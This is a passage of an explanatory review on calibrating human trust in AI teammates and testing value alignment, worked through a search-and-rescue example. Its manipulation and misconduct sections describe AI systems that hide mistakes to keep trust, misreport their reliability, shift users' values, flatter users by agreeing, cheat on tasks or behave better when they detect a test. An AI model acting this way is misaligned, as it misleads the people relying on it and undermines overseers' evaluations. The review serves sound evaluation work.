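In the model, trust at site i is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution with parameters αᵢ and βᵢ. These work as running totals of good and bad experiences with the AI, and average trust is αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ). After each site, one of the totals goes up:

αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ × vˢ

βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + (1 − Pᵢ) × vᶠ

Pᵢ is 1 if the recommended action would have given the searcher at least as much reward as the alternative, and 0 otherwise. The comparison uses the searcher's own weights and what was actually inside the site. The steps vˢ and vᶠ vary from person to person, so the same failure can lower one searcher's trust much more than another's.

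Suppose a searcher has a health weight of 0.8 and a time weight of 0.2, while the AI's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. As before, an injury and a deployment each subtract 10 points. By the searcher's weights, deploying the robot loses 2 points and going in without it loses 8 times the probability of a threat, so the robot is worth using when that probability exceeds 25 per cent. By the AI's weights, deploying the robot loses 7 points and going in without it loses only 3 even when a threat is certain, so the AI never recommends the robot.

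If 23 of 40 sites hold threats, the AI's advice is bad at those 23 and good at the other 17. A searcher who starts at Beta(5, 5), with both steps equal to 1, ends the mission with an average trust of (5 + 17) / 50 = 0.44. An AI with the same weights as the searcher and perfect scans would give good advice at every site, and average trust would reach (5 + 40) / 50 = 0.90.

The model also predicts what the searcher will do. The probability of accepting a recommendation is

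t + (1 − t) × p

where t is trust and p is the probability that the searcher would have chosen the same action without advice. At a site with a 70 per cent chance of a threat, this searcher would almost never choose to go in unprotected (p is about 0.03 with the settings in Bhat's simulation). With trust at 0.44, the searcher still follows the AI's advice to do so about 45 per cent of the time. In this model, trusting the AI means following it without weighing up the advice, so even moderate trust in a misaligned AI is dangerous.

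Trust also affects what the AI can learn. A searcher may accept advice because they agree with it or because they trust the AI, so an acceptance reveals less about their weights as trust rises. A refusal is equally informative at every level of trust, because the model assumes that people who refuse have set the advice aside and chosen by their own weights. The model therefore doesn't account for people who refuse only because they are suspicious of the AI.

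The Beta model has a single trust level for both yards and cellars, and it treats all failures the same way, so a bad scan and a lie would reduce trust by the same amount. However, Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept relying on capable partners who made occasional mistakes but quickly withdrew from partners they suspected of deception.

### Why risk matters

Bhat and colleagues simulated missions with many combinations of weights and threat levels. Mismatched weights reduced trust mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, a misaligned AI could keep the searcher's trust, and an aligned AI could lose it if both the AI and the searcher were extremely cautious. The arithmetic of the 40-site example shows how this happens.

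| Threats at 40 sites | AI's advice | Good advice / bad advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Always go straight in (misaligned) | 17 / 23 | 0.44 |
| 12 | Always go straight in (misaligned) | 28 / 12 | 0.66 |
| 12 | Always use the robot (aligned with a very cautious searcher) | 12 / 28 | 0.34 |

The searcher in the last row and the AI both have a health weight of 0.95, so both would want the robot even after a nearly clean scan. The AI chooses by expected reward, but the searcher judges its advice by what happened. Whenever the site turns out to be empty, the robot has wasted time, and the searcher counts the advice as a failure.

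If people judge advice by its outcome, a reckless AI can earn more trust than a careful one by being lucky. People's trust will then be badly calibrated wherever serious harm is rare, even after plenty of experience with the AI.

### Higher trust without better results

Bhat and colleagues then ran the task with 24 University of Michigan students. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, 23 of them with threats, and reported their trust on a slider after every site. The AI used a different strategy in each mission. The non-learner assumed that the student shared its fixed weights. The non-adaptive learner inferred the student's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive learner adopted the inferred weights.

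| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

All the differences were significant except the one in performance. Learning a student's weights had almost no effect on trust unless the AI also acted on them. When it acted on them, students trusted it more, found the work easier and thought they were performing better.

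The performance score combined remaining health and remaining time according to each student's own stated priorities, so it should have favoured the adaptive AI. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Bhat and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the students could see the drone's threat estimate and usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted in much the same way in every mission. The adaptive AI mostly learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

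Alignment can therefore raise trust without improving results. The higher trust would be more useful when the AI has information that the person lacks, but in those cases it would also do more harm if the AI were wrong.

Personal alignment may not be necessary for trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2024) describes two experiments with 54 people in total. In one, the AI started with a good estimate, based on earlier data, of what people generally care about, and adapting to each individual brought no apparent benefit to trust or performance. In the other, the AI started with no such estimate, and adapting raised trust and perceived performance but not actual performance. If most people have similar priorities for a task, a designer may get most of the trust by matching the AI's priorities to the average person's.

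Bhat and colleagues also question whether a person's values are the best ones for the team. A searcher with a health weight of 0.95 would want the armoured robot at practically every site. In the student study, each deployment took about 15 seconds, so 40 of them would take 10 of the mission's 25 minutes, including more than four minutes at the 17 empty sites. An AI that adopted this searcher's weights would recommend all of these deployments. Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between matching a person's values completely and ignoring them, but don't say how to find it.

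### Planning around trust

An AI can also plan for the effect of its advice on trust. In Bhat's task, trust is the state of a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions one after another. The AI picks the recommendation with the highest value of

expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next trust level

where γ sets how much the future counts. A recommendation that scores slightly worse at this site may be the better choice if it makes the searcher more likely to accept advice later.

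Such an AI can gain the most trust early on. In the worked example, one success at the start raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55. After 40 sites, another success raises it only from 0.44 to 0.45, because the totals are already large.

Bhat and Shi describe earlier systems that use the same idea. One adjusts how much information its interface shows according to the person's trust and workload. In another, a robot arm moves easy objects first to build trust and turns to harder ones when trust is high. This order may reduce unnecessary interruptions, but the person's trust could be highest when the arm starts the work it is worst at, and success with easy objects is weak evidence that it can handle difficult ones.

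In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) make the person's state of mind part of the alignment problem itself. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the AI can't see everything that matters. Each state has two parts. The first, e, is the state of the task, which the AI can observe. The second, p, is the person's internal state, including trust, expectations and comfort, which the AI has to estimate from cues such as speech, posture and facial expression. Any action can change both parts, and so can doing nothing. Reward has two parts as well:

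R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

The first part rewards progress on the task, and the second rewards the person's satisfaction with the interaction. If a user's trust is falling, the AI might sacrifice some speed to rebuild it, either by slowing down or by explaining its movements. Explanation is one of several actions that can change trust.

Tsoi and colleagues also allow people's values to change as they work with an AI, but leave models of that change to future work.

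The preliminary evidence comes from students who were told to steer a Boston Dynamics Spot robot around obstacles, sometimes competently and sometimes incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the competent driving higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This supports the premise that a robot's behaviour affects how people see it. But a person drove the robot, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI could estimate people's trust or choose how to influence it.

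### The manipulation objection

Tsoi and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. An AI that can improve a person's state of mind can use the same ability to harm it, a problem they call "influential inseparability". The danger is concrete here because the reward function lets the AI earn reward by changing the person who determines that reward.

Tsoi and colleagues reply that an AI's actions influence people whether or not anyone models the influence. If designers ignore it, the AI is free to exploit people's biases without safeguards. A designer who models trust explicitly can limit how fast the AI may change it, or penalize actions that reduce the person's autonomy. They propose both safeguards but haven't built them.

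This is a good argument for measuring influence, but a weaker one for rewarding the AI for it. A designer could track trust to detect manipulation without making satisfaction part of the AI's objective. Limiting how fast the AI can raise trust wouldn't be enough on its own. With a limit of 0.01 per site, the AI could still raise trust by 0.4 over 40 sites.

The choice of satisfaction reward, r_sat, matters more. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that, depending on the task, it might reward high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprises. An AI rewarded for high trust gains by hiding its mistakes. An AI rewarded for pleasant surprises gains by keeping expectations low, perhaps by overstating how long the armoured robot takes to arrive. Rewarding accurate expectations would give the AI a reason to lower trust that is too high, but someone would have to check the AI's reliability independently,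 or it could meet the target by misreporting how reliable it is.

The weights can also match because the person's values changed. If the AI persuades the cautious searcher to lower their health weight from 0.8 to 0.3, the two sets of weights match perfectly. A test that only compares weights can't distinguish this from the AI learning what the searcher cared about.

### Agreeing with people or correcting them

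An AI can also win trust by agreeing with people, which may make it less useful when they are wrong. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes switching between an AI trained to agree with people and one trained to correct them.

They assume that people ignore advice when they feel confident. When people are unsure, they follow the AI with probability

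r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with the person)

Suppose a searcher feels confident at half the sites and is right at 90 per cent of those, but at only 50 per cent of the others. The AI is right at 80 per cent of the sites where the searcher is unsure. If the AI always agrees with the searcher's confident judgements, r is 1 and the team is right 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85 per cent of the time. If the AI disagrees with 30 per cent of those judgements, r falls to 0.7, the team's accuracy at the uncertain sites drops to 71 per cent, and its overall accuracy drops to 80.5 per cent.

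Under simplifying assumptions, Amin and colleagues proved that a single model trained both to agree with people and to correct them must give up some of one for the other whenever the two tasks call for different settings. They therefore trained two models and built a system that shows the person the advice of whichever is more confident. They tested it on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

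| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system produced the best team, but it would have done 7.5 points better without a person. The teams were also simulated. Amin and colleagues used 4,644 human annotations to model people's answers and confidence, then applied their assumed rule for when people take advice. The experiment shows that switching would help people who follow that rule, but it doesn't test whether real people follow it.

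The rule also makes agreement look safer than it is. In the model, confident people never change their minds, so the AI loses nothing by endorsing their mistakes. A real searcher who is confidently wrong about an empty cellar might listen to a warning, but an AI trained to agree wouldn't give one. The trust it gains by agreeing is poor evidence that it deserves trust at the next site.

### What people's trust responds to

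Publishing accurate performance figures for an AI may not be enough to calibrate people's trust in it. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals each rated their trust in 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems. Trust depended most on a familiar interface (an effect of 0.71), agreement among colleagues (0.64) and explainability (0.63), and much less on stated accuracy (0.10).

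Ríos-Díaz attributes 80.3 per cent of the total effect to "process signals", such as explainability and supervision, and the rest to outcome signals, such as accuracy and the patient's prognosis. The study varied five process signals and three outcome signals, so the process signals would have accounted for 62.5 per cent of the total even if all eight had been equally influential. The size of each effect also depends on how strongly the descriptions differed, and reading that a system is accurate may not affect trust in the same way as seeing it get cases right. Still, explainability affected trust about six times as much as accuracy did, so an explanation can easily raise trust by more than the system's performance justifies.

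Other surveys rank the influences differently. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, surveyed 41 health professionals about trust and found that clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability, though the professionals still wanted explanations to help with their work. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy mattered more to the public than any other attribute. People may prioritize accuracy when asked about it directly and still respond to more familiar cues when they judge a particular system. However, these studies differ too much in methods and participants to confirm this.

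Clinicians often don't evaluate the AI system themselves. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found that participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, and that clinicians reported little support for dealing with the AI's errors. Relying on a hospital's approval is reasonable if the hospital has tested the system on similar patients, but otherwise the approval raises trust without providing any evidence that the system deserves it.

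Repeated use can also increase trust. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one participant felt more confident by the third use of a scheduling system. Another said they trusted the system completely, though they hadn't understood its advice at first. Familiarity may have improved their understanding, but feeling more at ease with an AI doesn't show that its schedules are safe.

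### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Questionnaires measure trust more directly than reliance does, but they don't predict reliance very well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated willingness to depend on an AI and how often they agreed with its advice, so stated willingness accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one participant said they checked because they distrusted it. Low trust can therefore be a sign that someone is supervising the AI properly.

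Researchers judge calibration by comparing when people rely on the AI with when it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes: following correct advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. This separation is necessary because people with the same overall accuracy can rely on the AI differently. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time in a task with two possible answers. Someone who always follows it is right 80 per cent of the time but never catches an error. Someone who follows 90 per cent of its correct advice and overrides 40 per cent of its wrong advice does catch errors, but is also right 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80.

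The two kinds of error can also change by very different amounts. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares doctors' trust in an agentic version of a model with their trust in a version that only reasons. Unjustified rejection (rejecting good answers) was 4.6 per cent for the agentic version and 52.9 per cent for the other, but overreliance (accepting bad answers) differed much less, at 23.9 and 27.4 per cent.

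### When lower trust helps

Trust that matches an AI's accuracy can still be too high if the AI repeats what the person already knows. Suppose a searcher starts with even odds of a threat, then sees a wire across a doorway, which favours a threat by three to one. A neighbour's report that the house is empty favours no threat by six to one. Together, they make the odds of a threat 3 to 6, a probability of 33 per cent.

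The AI now warns of a threat at odds of three to one, but only because its camera has seen the same wire, so the warning adds no new evidence. The odds should stay at 3/6, a probability of 33 per cent. A searcher who treats the warning as new evidence multiplies the odds by three again, gets 9/6, and concludes that a threat is 60 per cent likely. A searcher who distrusts the AI and gives it half its normal weight multiplies the odds by √3 instead and gets 46 per cent, which is closer but still too high.

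Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, generalize this example. The person's evidence and the AI's evidence each take the form of log-odds, and the person combines them as

person's log-odds + trust weight × AI's log-odds

A trust weight of 1 gives the AI's evidence its full value. "Correlation neglect" means using this formula without allowing for overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who allowed for overlap correctly would never do worse on average with the AI than without it. Under correlation neglect, advice can reduce accuracy if

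overlap > 1 − (trust weight)/2

Suppose a person is right 76 per cent of the time alone, gives the AI full weight and shares 90 per cent of its evidence. By Kong's formulas, the AI helps this person only if it is right at least 74 per cent of the time alone. If its accuracy is above about 77 per cent, it does better without the person. If the person gives the AI half as much weight, the first threshold falls to about 71 per cent, so fewer weak AIs do harm, but the AI starts to outperform the team at a slightly lower accuracy.

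The possible harm in this example is small. In the worst case, an AI that is right about 65 per cent of the time reduces the person's accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent.

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing advice from one of two older language models. The advice raised accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent, even though workers gave it only about 0.285 of its proper weight. With GPT-4o, the team was right 85.1 per cent of the time and the AI alone 88.4 per cent. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5 per cent and the AI alone 78.7 per cent, too close to tell which did better.

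At a trust weight of 0.285, advice can cause harm only when overlap exceeds about 86 per cent. Kong and colleagues estimated overlaps of 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. Their data therefore show the usual loss from trusting a good AI too little, while the protective effect of low trust remains theoretical.

They also simulated a rule that chose the worker's answer or the AI's, whichever was more likely to be right. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, whereas workers could read Llama's reasoning. Being able to tell Llama's good answers from its bad ones helped workers more than a well-chosen average level of trust would have.

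### Raising and lowering trust in practice

The first step is to find out which error people are making. If they often override correct advice, they need evidence that the AI is reliable. If they often follow wrong advice, they need warnings or more chances to check, and a campaign to build trust would make the problem worse.

Evidence about an AI's performance works best when it comes from cases like the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) draws on a study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Giving the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. In the search task, the AI could report that its scans were right in 19 of the last 20 yards but only 11 of the last 20 cellars. This would raise trust in its yard scans and lower trust in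 its cellar scans, which a single accuracy figure can't do. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better, so calibrating trust may not always require explaining how the system works.

Designers can also warn people about the kinds of cases an AI handles badly. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that, in Xu's experiment on skin disease, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle but worse when an image had unusual features or irrelevant marks. An interface that detects such marks could tell a doctor to rely less on the AI.

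When a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, the person needs a different warning. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about Kong's work, suggests showing a radiologist the AI's uncertainty and prompting them to look for other sources when its agreement might falsely confirm a wrong diagnosis. The AI could also state what its advice is based on. A searcher who has already seen the wire at a door and reads "based on the wire at the door" can tell that the AI's warning isn't a second piece of evidence.

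*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan, 2025) proposes changing the AI's behaviour as the user's trust changes. When trust is low, for example, an explanation can encourage the user to consider the advice more carefully. When trust is too high, it would be better to show the arguments against the AI's answer than another argument for it, because one-sided explanations often increase reliance on wrong answers.

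Such a system has to estimate the user's trust, so it raises the same worry about manipulation as Tsoi's proposal. A reasonable safeguard is for the AI to adjust trust only with information the user can check, such as its record in cellars, and for someone else to keep that record. People who lose trust for good reason also need to be able to act on it. A clinician who spots an error but has no time to investigate it and nobody to report it to may keep relying on the AI.

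## Testing whether the AI teammate is aligned

Suppose the commander of the search mission has to approve the AI before any searcher uses it. The commander can test what the AI is trying to achieve, ask searchers how they perceive it, and record what they do with its advice. These measures can give different results. In Bhat and Shi's experiment, adapting to people's values raised their trust but not the team's performance. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, consider it essential to find out whether aligned systems are better and whether users trust them more. The commander needs to answer these two questions separately.

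### Matching weights and matching choices

Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to test whether a person understands an AI's reward function. In two of them, the person describes how the AI decides, or picks the AI's goals from a list and weighs them against each other. In the other two, the person picks the plan the AI would rate highest, or tries to demonstrate the best plan and loses marks for any reward the demonstration misses.

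The tests about goals compare the person's statements with the true ones:

score = (statements in both sets) / (statements in either set)

Suppose the search AI has two goals, health and time, and weighs health more heavily. Three statements are then true: the AI values health, it values time, and it values health more than time. A searcher who lists all three but adds an unranked concern for bystanders scores 3/4. A searcher who names the right goals but thinks time matters more scores 2/4. The score reflects only the order of the weights, so a searcher can get full marks without knowing whether the AI's health weight is 0.6 or 0.95.

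Sanneman later tested four measures of reward alignment on people and ran a factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together. The analysis indicated two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar a person's goals and weights are to the AI's, and policy alignment is how similar their choices are. Two versions of the search task show how one can be high while the other is low.

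| | Searcher's health weight | AI's health weight | Chance of a threat at 40 sites | Sites where both choose the same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High feature alignment, low policy alignment | 0.58 | 0.60 | 70% at all 40 | 0 |
| Low feature alignment, high policy alignment | 0.55 | 0.85 | 5% at 20, 95% at 20 | 40 |

With a health weight of 0.58, the searcher wants the armoured robot only if the chance of a threat exceeds 72 per cent. The AI chooses it above 67 per cent, so they disagree at every site where the chance is 70 per cent. But the disagreement hardly matters, because by the searcher's weights the AI's choice loses only an extra 0.14 points per site.

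When every site is clearly safe or clearly dangerous, very different weights lead to the same choices. But if the team moves to a town where every site has a 50 per cent chance of a threat, the AI with a health weight of 0.85 will call for the robot each time, and a searcher with a weight of 0.55 will lose an extra 1.75 points per site. The commander therefore learns more about alignment from the reward lost than from the similarity of the weights or the number of matching choices.

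In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) found larger failures in simulated robots. They measured how similar a robot's weights were to a user's, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, and how much reward the user would give the resulting behaviour. In some navigation problems, weights with a similarity of about 0.95 led to routes with a normalized reward below 0.25. Across three kinds of task, the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.41 to 0.45.

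Measuring reward can also mislead, because a robot that does well in one setting may do badly in another. The correlation between reward in training and in test settings averaged 0.80 for serving drinks, but only 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving. So the commander should test the AI on sites like those where searchers will work, including some where the right decision is a close one.

If searchers can't state their weights as numbers, the tester can ask them to rank possible outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares such rankings with those of a reward function, using a version of Kendall's coefficient.

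### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked how few questions would settle whether an AI is aligned with a person. They wanted something like a driving test, which an examiner can give to any candidate. By their definition, an AI is aligned if, in every state s,

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the most reward the person could expect from state s onwards, V(s) is what they can expect if the AI acts, and ε is the loss they will tolerate. Exact alignment means ε is 0.

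Most of the possible questions are redundant. Suppose the drone reports the chance of a threat in steps of 10 percentage points, from 10 to 90, and the searcher has a health weight of 0.6. This searcher wants the robot at 70 per cent and above. The tester could ask about all nine readings, but two are enough:

- At 60 per cent, does the AI prefer going straight in? If so, its time weight is more than 0.6 times its health weight.
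- At 70 per cent, does it prefer the robot? If so, its time weight is less than 0.7 times its health weight.

An AI that answers yes to both questions will also agree with the searcher at the other seven readings. Its health weight could be anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.62, and the tester doesn't need to know the exact figure.

Brown and colleagues do the same with more goals. They turn each question into an inequality and discard any that the others imply. In a grid world where a robot had to reach a goal and stay out of the water, two preference questions were enough to check any robot that met their assumptions. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions, chosen from 100 that the person had already answered.

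In such a test, the AI only states which of two outcomes it prefers, so a tester can in principle verify alignment, in the narrow sense of matching rewards, without any explanation to the user.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, though. The AI has to act consistently on a reward function that is a weighted sum of goals, and the tester has to use the same goals and know the right answers. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was only 72 per cent accurate. If half the candidates were aligned and the test was equally accurate on aligned and misaligned AIs, 28 per cent of those that passed would be misaligned.

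Language-model agents may not meet the first assumption. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found discrepancies between the values models state and the actions they select. But Brown and colleagues point out that questions about actions alone can't prove exact alignment, because an AI that is indifferent between two actions may pick the right one during the test and the wrong one later.

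*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* raises two more objections. Such a test can detect a wrong reward function but can't repair it, and it can't check situations that never came up in training. The second objection is too broad, because Brown and colleagues proved that two questions are enough to determine whether an AI is approximately aligned across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward function. However, the tester has to construct two special environments and see everything the AI would do in them, which isn't practical for a real town.

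### What users perceive

Hegemann and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles an academic's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The academic values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses and cites the academic's rules. This follows the precedents correctly but misses the values behind them, because the academic would have put care for the student above the rule in a case this serious and granted the extension.

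Their Perceived Value Alignment Scale measures how far users feel that a system shares their values, goals and preferences. Hegemann and colleagues took 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires, reduced them to 274, and kept the 106 that experts rated as relevant. They then asked 607 people to rate these statements after seeing an AI in one of six scenarios, such as a household robot or a travel agent. After further cuts and a check on an independent sample of 259 people, 13 statements remained, in two groups:

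- *Value understanding* has eight statements about whether the system grasps what matters to the user, for example that it "knows why I prefer a certain action".
- *Value manifestation* has five statements about whether its actions reflect what matters, for example that it "led me away from what I wanted". All five are negative, so the tester reverses the scores.

Users rate each statement from 1 to 5. The tester averages the understanding and manifestation ratings separately, then averages the two results to get an overall score. An academic who still finds the assistant sympathetic might give it 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation. The overall score of 3 would hide the low manifestation score, so Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting all three.

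Perceived alignment overlaps with trust but isn't the same thing. Total trust correlated at 0.637 with value manifestation and 0.595 with value understanding, so it accounts for about 41 and 35 per cent of the variance in those measures. These correlations can't show whether people trust a system because it seems aligned, or the reverse.

Scores on the scale vary with the AI's behaviour. People gave lower scores to a car that made a risky left turn than to one that waited, and to a travel agent that planned a trip to London, Ontario, instead of London, England. The differences in value manifestation were large, at 0.81 and 0.96 standard deviations, while those in value understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

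Choosing the wrong London is mainly a failure of competence, although this travel agent also ignored the user's budget. A search AI with exactly the right weights but a faulty scanner could therefore get a low score. The split into two factors may also be partly due to the wording, since all the understanding statements are positive and all the manifestation statements are negative. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would make the two scores diverge.

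No norms exist for the scale, so the commander can't treat a particular score as a pass mark. The scores are useful for comparing two systems, or one system before and after an update. They also depend on what users have seen, so the assistant's score may stay high if the academic never reads the refusal. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn only to appear understanding, and they recommend also measuring behaviour in ways that don't depend on users' impressions.

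### Interviews about what the AI has inferred

A low score doesn't reveal what the AI has misunderstood. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, developed an interview method that can. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot called Day for about a month. They then spent up to two hours examining what an AI had inferred about them, using three kinds of probe:

- *Extraction:* The AI drew a map of the topics each person had discussed, with evidence from the chats.
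- *Embodiment:* The AI answered questions as if it were the participant, who rated four versions of each answer without knowing how the AI had produced them.
- *Explanation:* The AI filled in a 57-item values questionnaire on the participant's behalf and gave its reasons. Participants compared the result with their own answers.

Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them. Converted to percentages, their ratings averaged 77 per cent for answers based on their chats, 51 per cent for answers based on random values, and 35 per cent for answers designed to express the opposite of their views. Because even random values scored 51 per cent, a tester needs a similar baseline to interpret the 77.

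The AI's questionnaire scores correlated moderately with people's own, at about 0.58. On a six-point scale, 30.1 per cent of its scores matched exactly and 63.6 per cent were within one point. Even so, 13 of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

One participant's reaction shows why a user's agreement is weak evidence of alignment. He had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 for importance. The AI rated it 2 and explained that he didn't really think about it, though the topic had never come up in the chats. He accepted the explanation and began to doubt his own answer. The test is supposed to use the participant's judgment as the standard, so an explanation that changes his mind can make the AI's wrong rating look correct.

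The tester should record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, as Yun and colleagues did, and ask about any later change of mind. Some changes may be real insights. One participant had given caring for nature a 5, saw that the AI had given it a 2, and decided that she did care about nature but wasn't doing much for it.

The participants were a small group in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' contacts. Interviews like these also take too long for routine comparisons and are better suited to finding faults. For example, before going away, the academic could have asked the assistant to answer some made-up requests and explain its answers. If it had refused a student with a family emergency "for consistency", the academic would have seen what was missing.

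### Counting the errors people catch

The tester should count right and wrong advice separately, as in the experiments on explanations, and so needs to decide first what makes advice right. In the Beta trust model, advice counts as right or wrong depending on what turned out to be inside the site. A fairer test would count advice as right if it was the better choice by the searcher's weights, given an accurate estimate of the threat. Otherwise, sensible caution at a site that turned out to be empty would count as an error.

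Suppose two teams use the same AI at 200 sites, and its advice is right at 160 of them. Team B's interface also shows the drone's pictures and the AI's record at similar sites. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Value understanding, from 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Value manifestation, from 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Right advice accepted | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
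| Wrong advice rejected | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Right decisions by the team | 156 of 200 (78%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Right decisions by the AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| Right decisions by the searcher alone | 70% | 70% |

Team B does better than either a searcher or the AI working alone. Team A does better than the searcher but worse than the AI, because its searchers reject eight good recommendations and only four bad ones. Yet Team A has higher scores for trust and perceived alignment, and it accepts 94 per cent of all advice, compared with 80 per cent for Team B. A commander who relied on those measures and the comparison with a lone searcher would choose Team A's interface.

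A team that performs slightly worse than the AI alone may still be worth having if people catch the AI's most dangerous mistakes. The tester should therefore also report errors by severity, since preventing one serious injury may justify many unnecessary trips by the armoured robot.

The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is to measure how well people catch its errors. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only ten mistakes at 200 sites. The tester can plant more mistakes and then adjust the results to the AI's real error rate, though frequent mistakes may make searchers unusually suspicious. Even with 40 mistakes, a catch rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

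These counts don't suit a coding agent that works for hours without asking for approval. In that case, the tester can plant faults in finished programs and count how many the reviewers find.

### Testing for misconduct

An agent may also break rules to finish a task. To measure this, a tester can give agents many tasks that are easier to finish by cheating and count how often they cheat. The tester might find, for example, that three agents cheat in 0.8, 8 and 50 per cent of runs.

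A team can use differences this large to rule systems out, but even the lowest rate doesn't show that an agent is safe. If that rate held in ordinary work, an agent that did 500 tasks a week would cheat about four times. The real rate could be lower if ordinary tasks offer less temptation, or higher if the agent behaves better when it detects a test. The team's tools and instructions may also change the rate, so the team should run similar tests in its own set-up.

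A clean record is limited evidence of alignment. If an agent completes n independent runs without misconduct, its true misconduct rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For example, 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1 per cent.

Misconduct tests also don't check whether an agent shares a particular user's priorities. The email assistant could pass all of them and still turn down the student.

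### When the results justify approval

The commander has good grounds to approve the AI for a particular kind of mission if all of these hold:

1. At realistic sites, including close calls, the AI's choices cost searchers little by their own weights.
2. Searchers and the AI together make better decisions than either does alone, and searchers catch most of the errors that could injure someone.
3. Misconduct tests in the team's own set-up find no serious violations, over enough runs to rule out a rate that the mission couldn't tolerate.
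4. Searchers trust the AI more where it is more reliable, for example in yards rather than cellars.

Perceived alignment isn't one of the four conditions, because a high score on it can't make up for failing any of them. A low score is still worth investigating before approval, because searchers may have noticed something the tests missed, or may refuse to use an AI that doesn't seem to understand them.

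Some disagreements between measures point to specific problems.

| Results | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights, but costly differences in choices | The AI and the searcher disagree about facts, such as how long the robot takes, or a small difference in weights changes the whole plan | Compare their beliefs about the task, then measure the lost reward again |
| Matching choices, but different weights | The test sites were too easy | Test more close calls |
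| Right answers about preferences, but misconduct during tasks | The AI's stated preferences don't predict its actions | Withhold approval |
| High value understanding, but low value manifestation | The AI communicates well but can't do what the user wants, or only appears to understand | Check its abilities and permissions, then interview users |
| High trust and perceived alignment, but few errors caught | Overreliance | Change the interface and test the team again |
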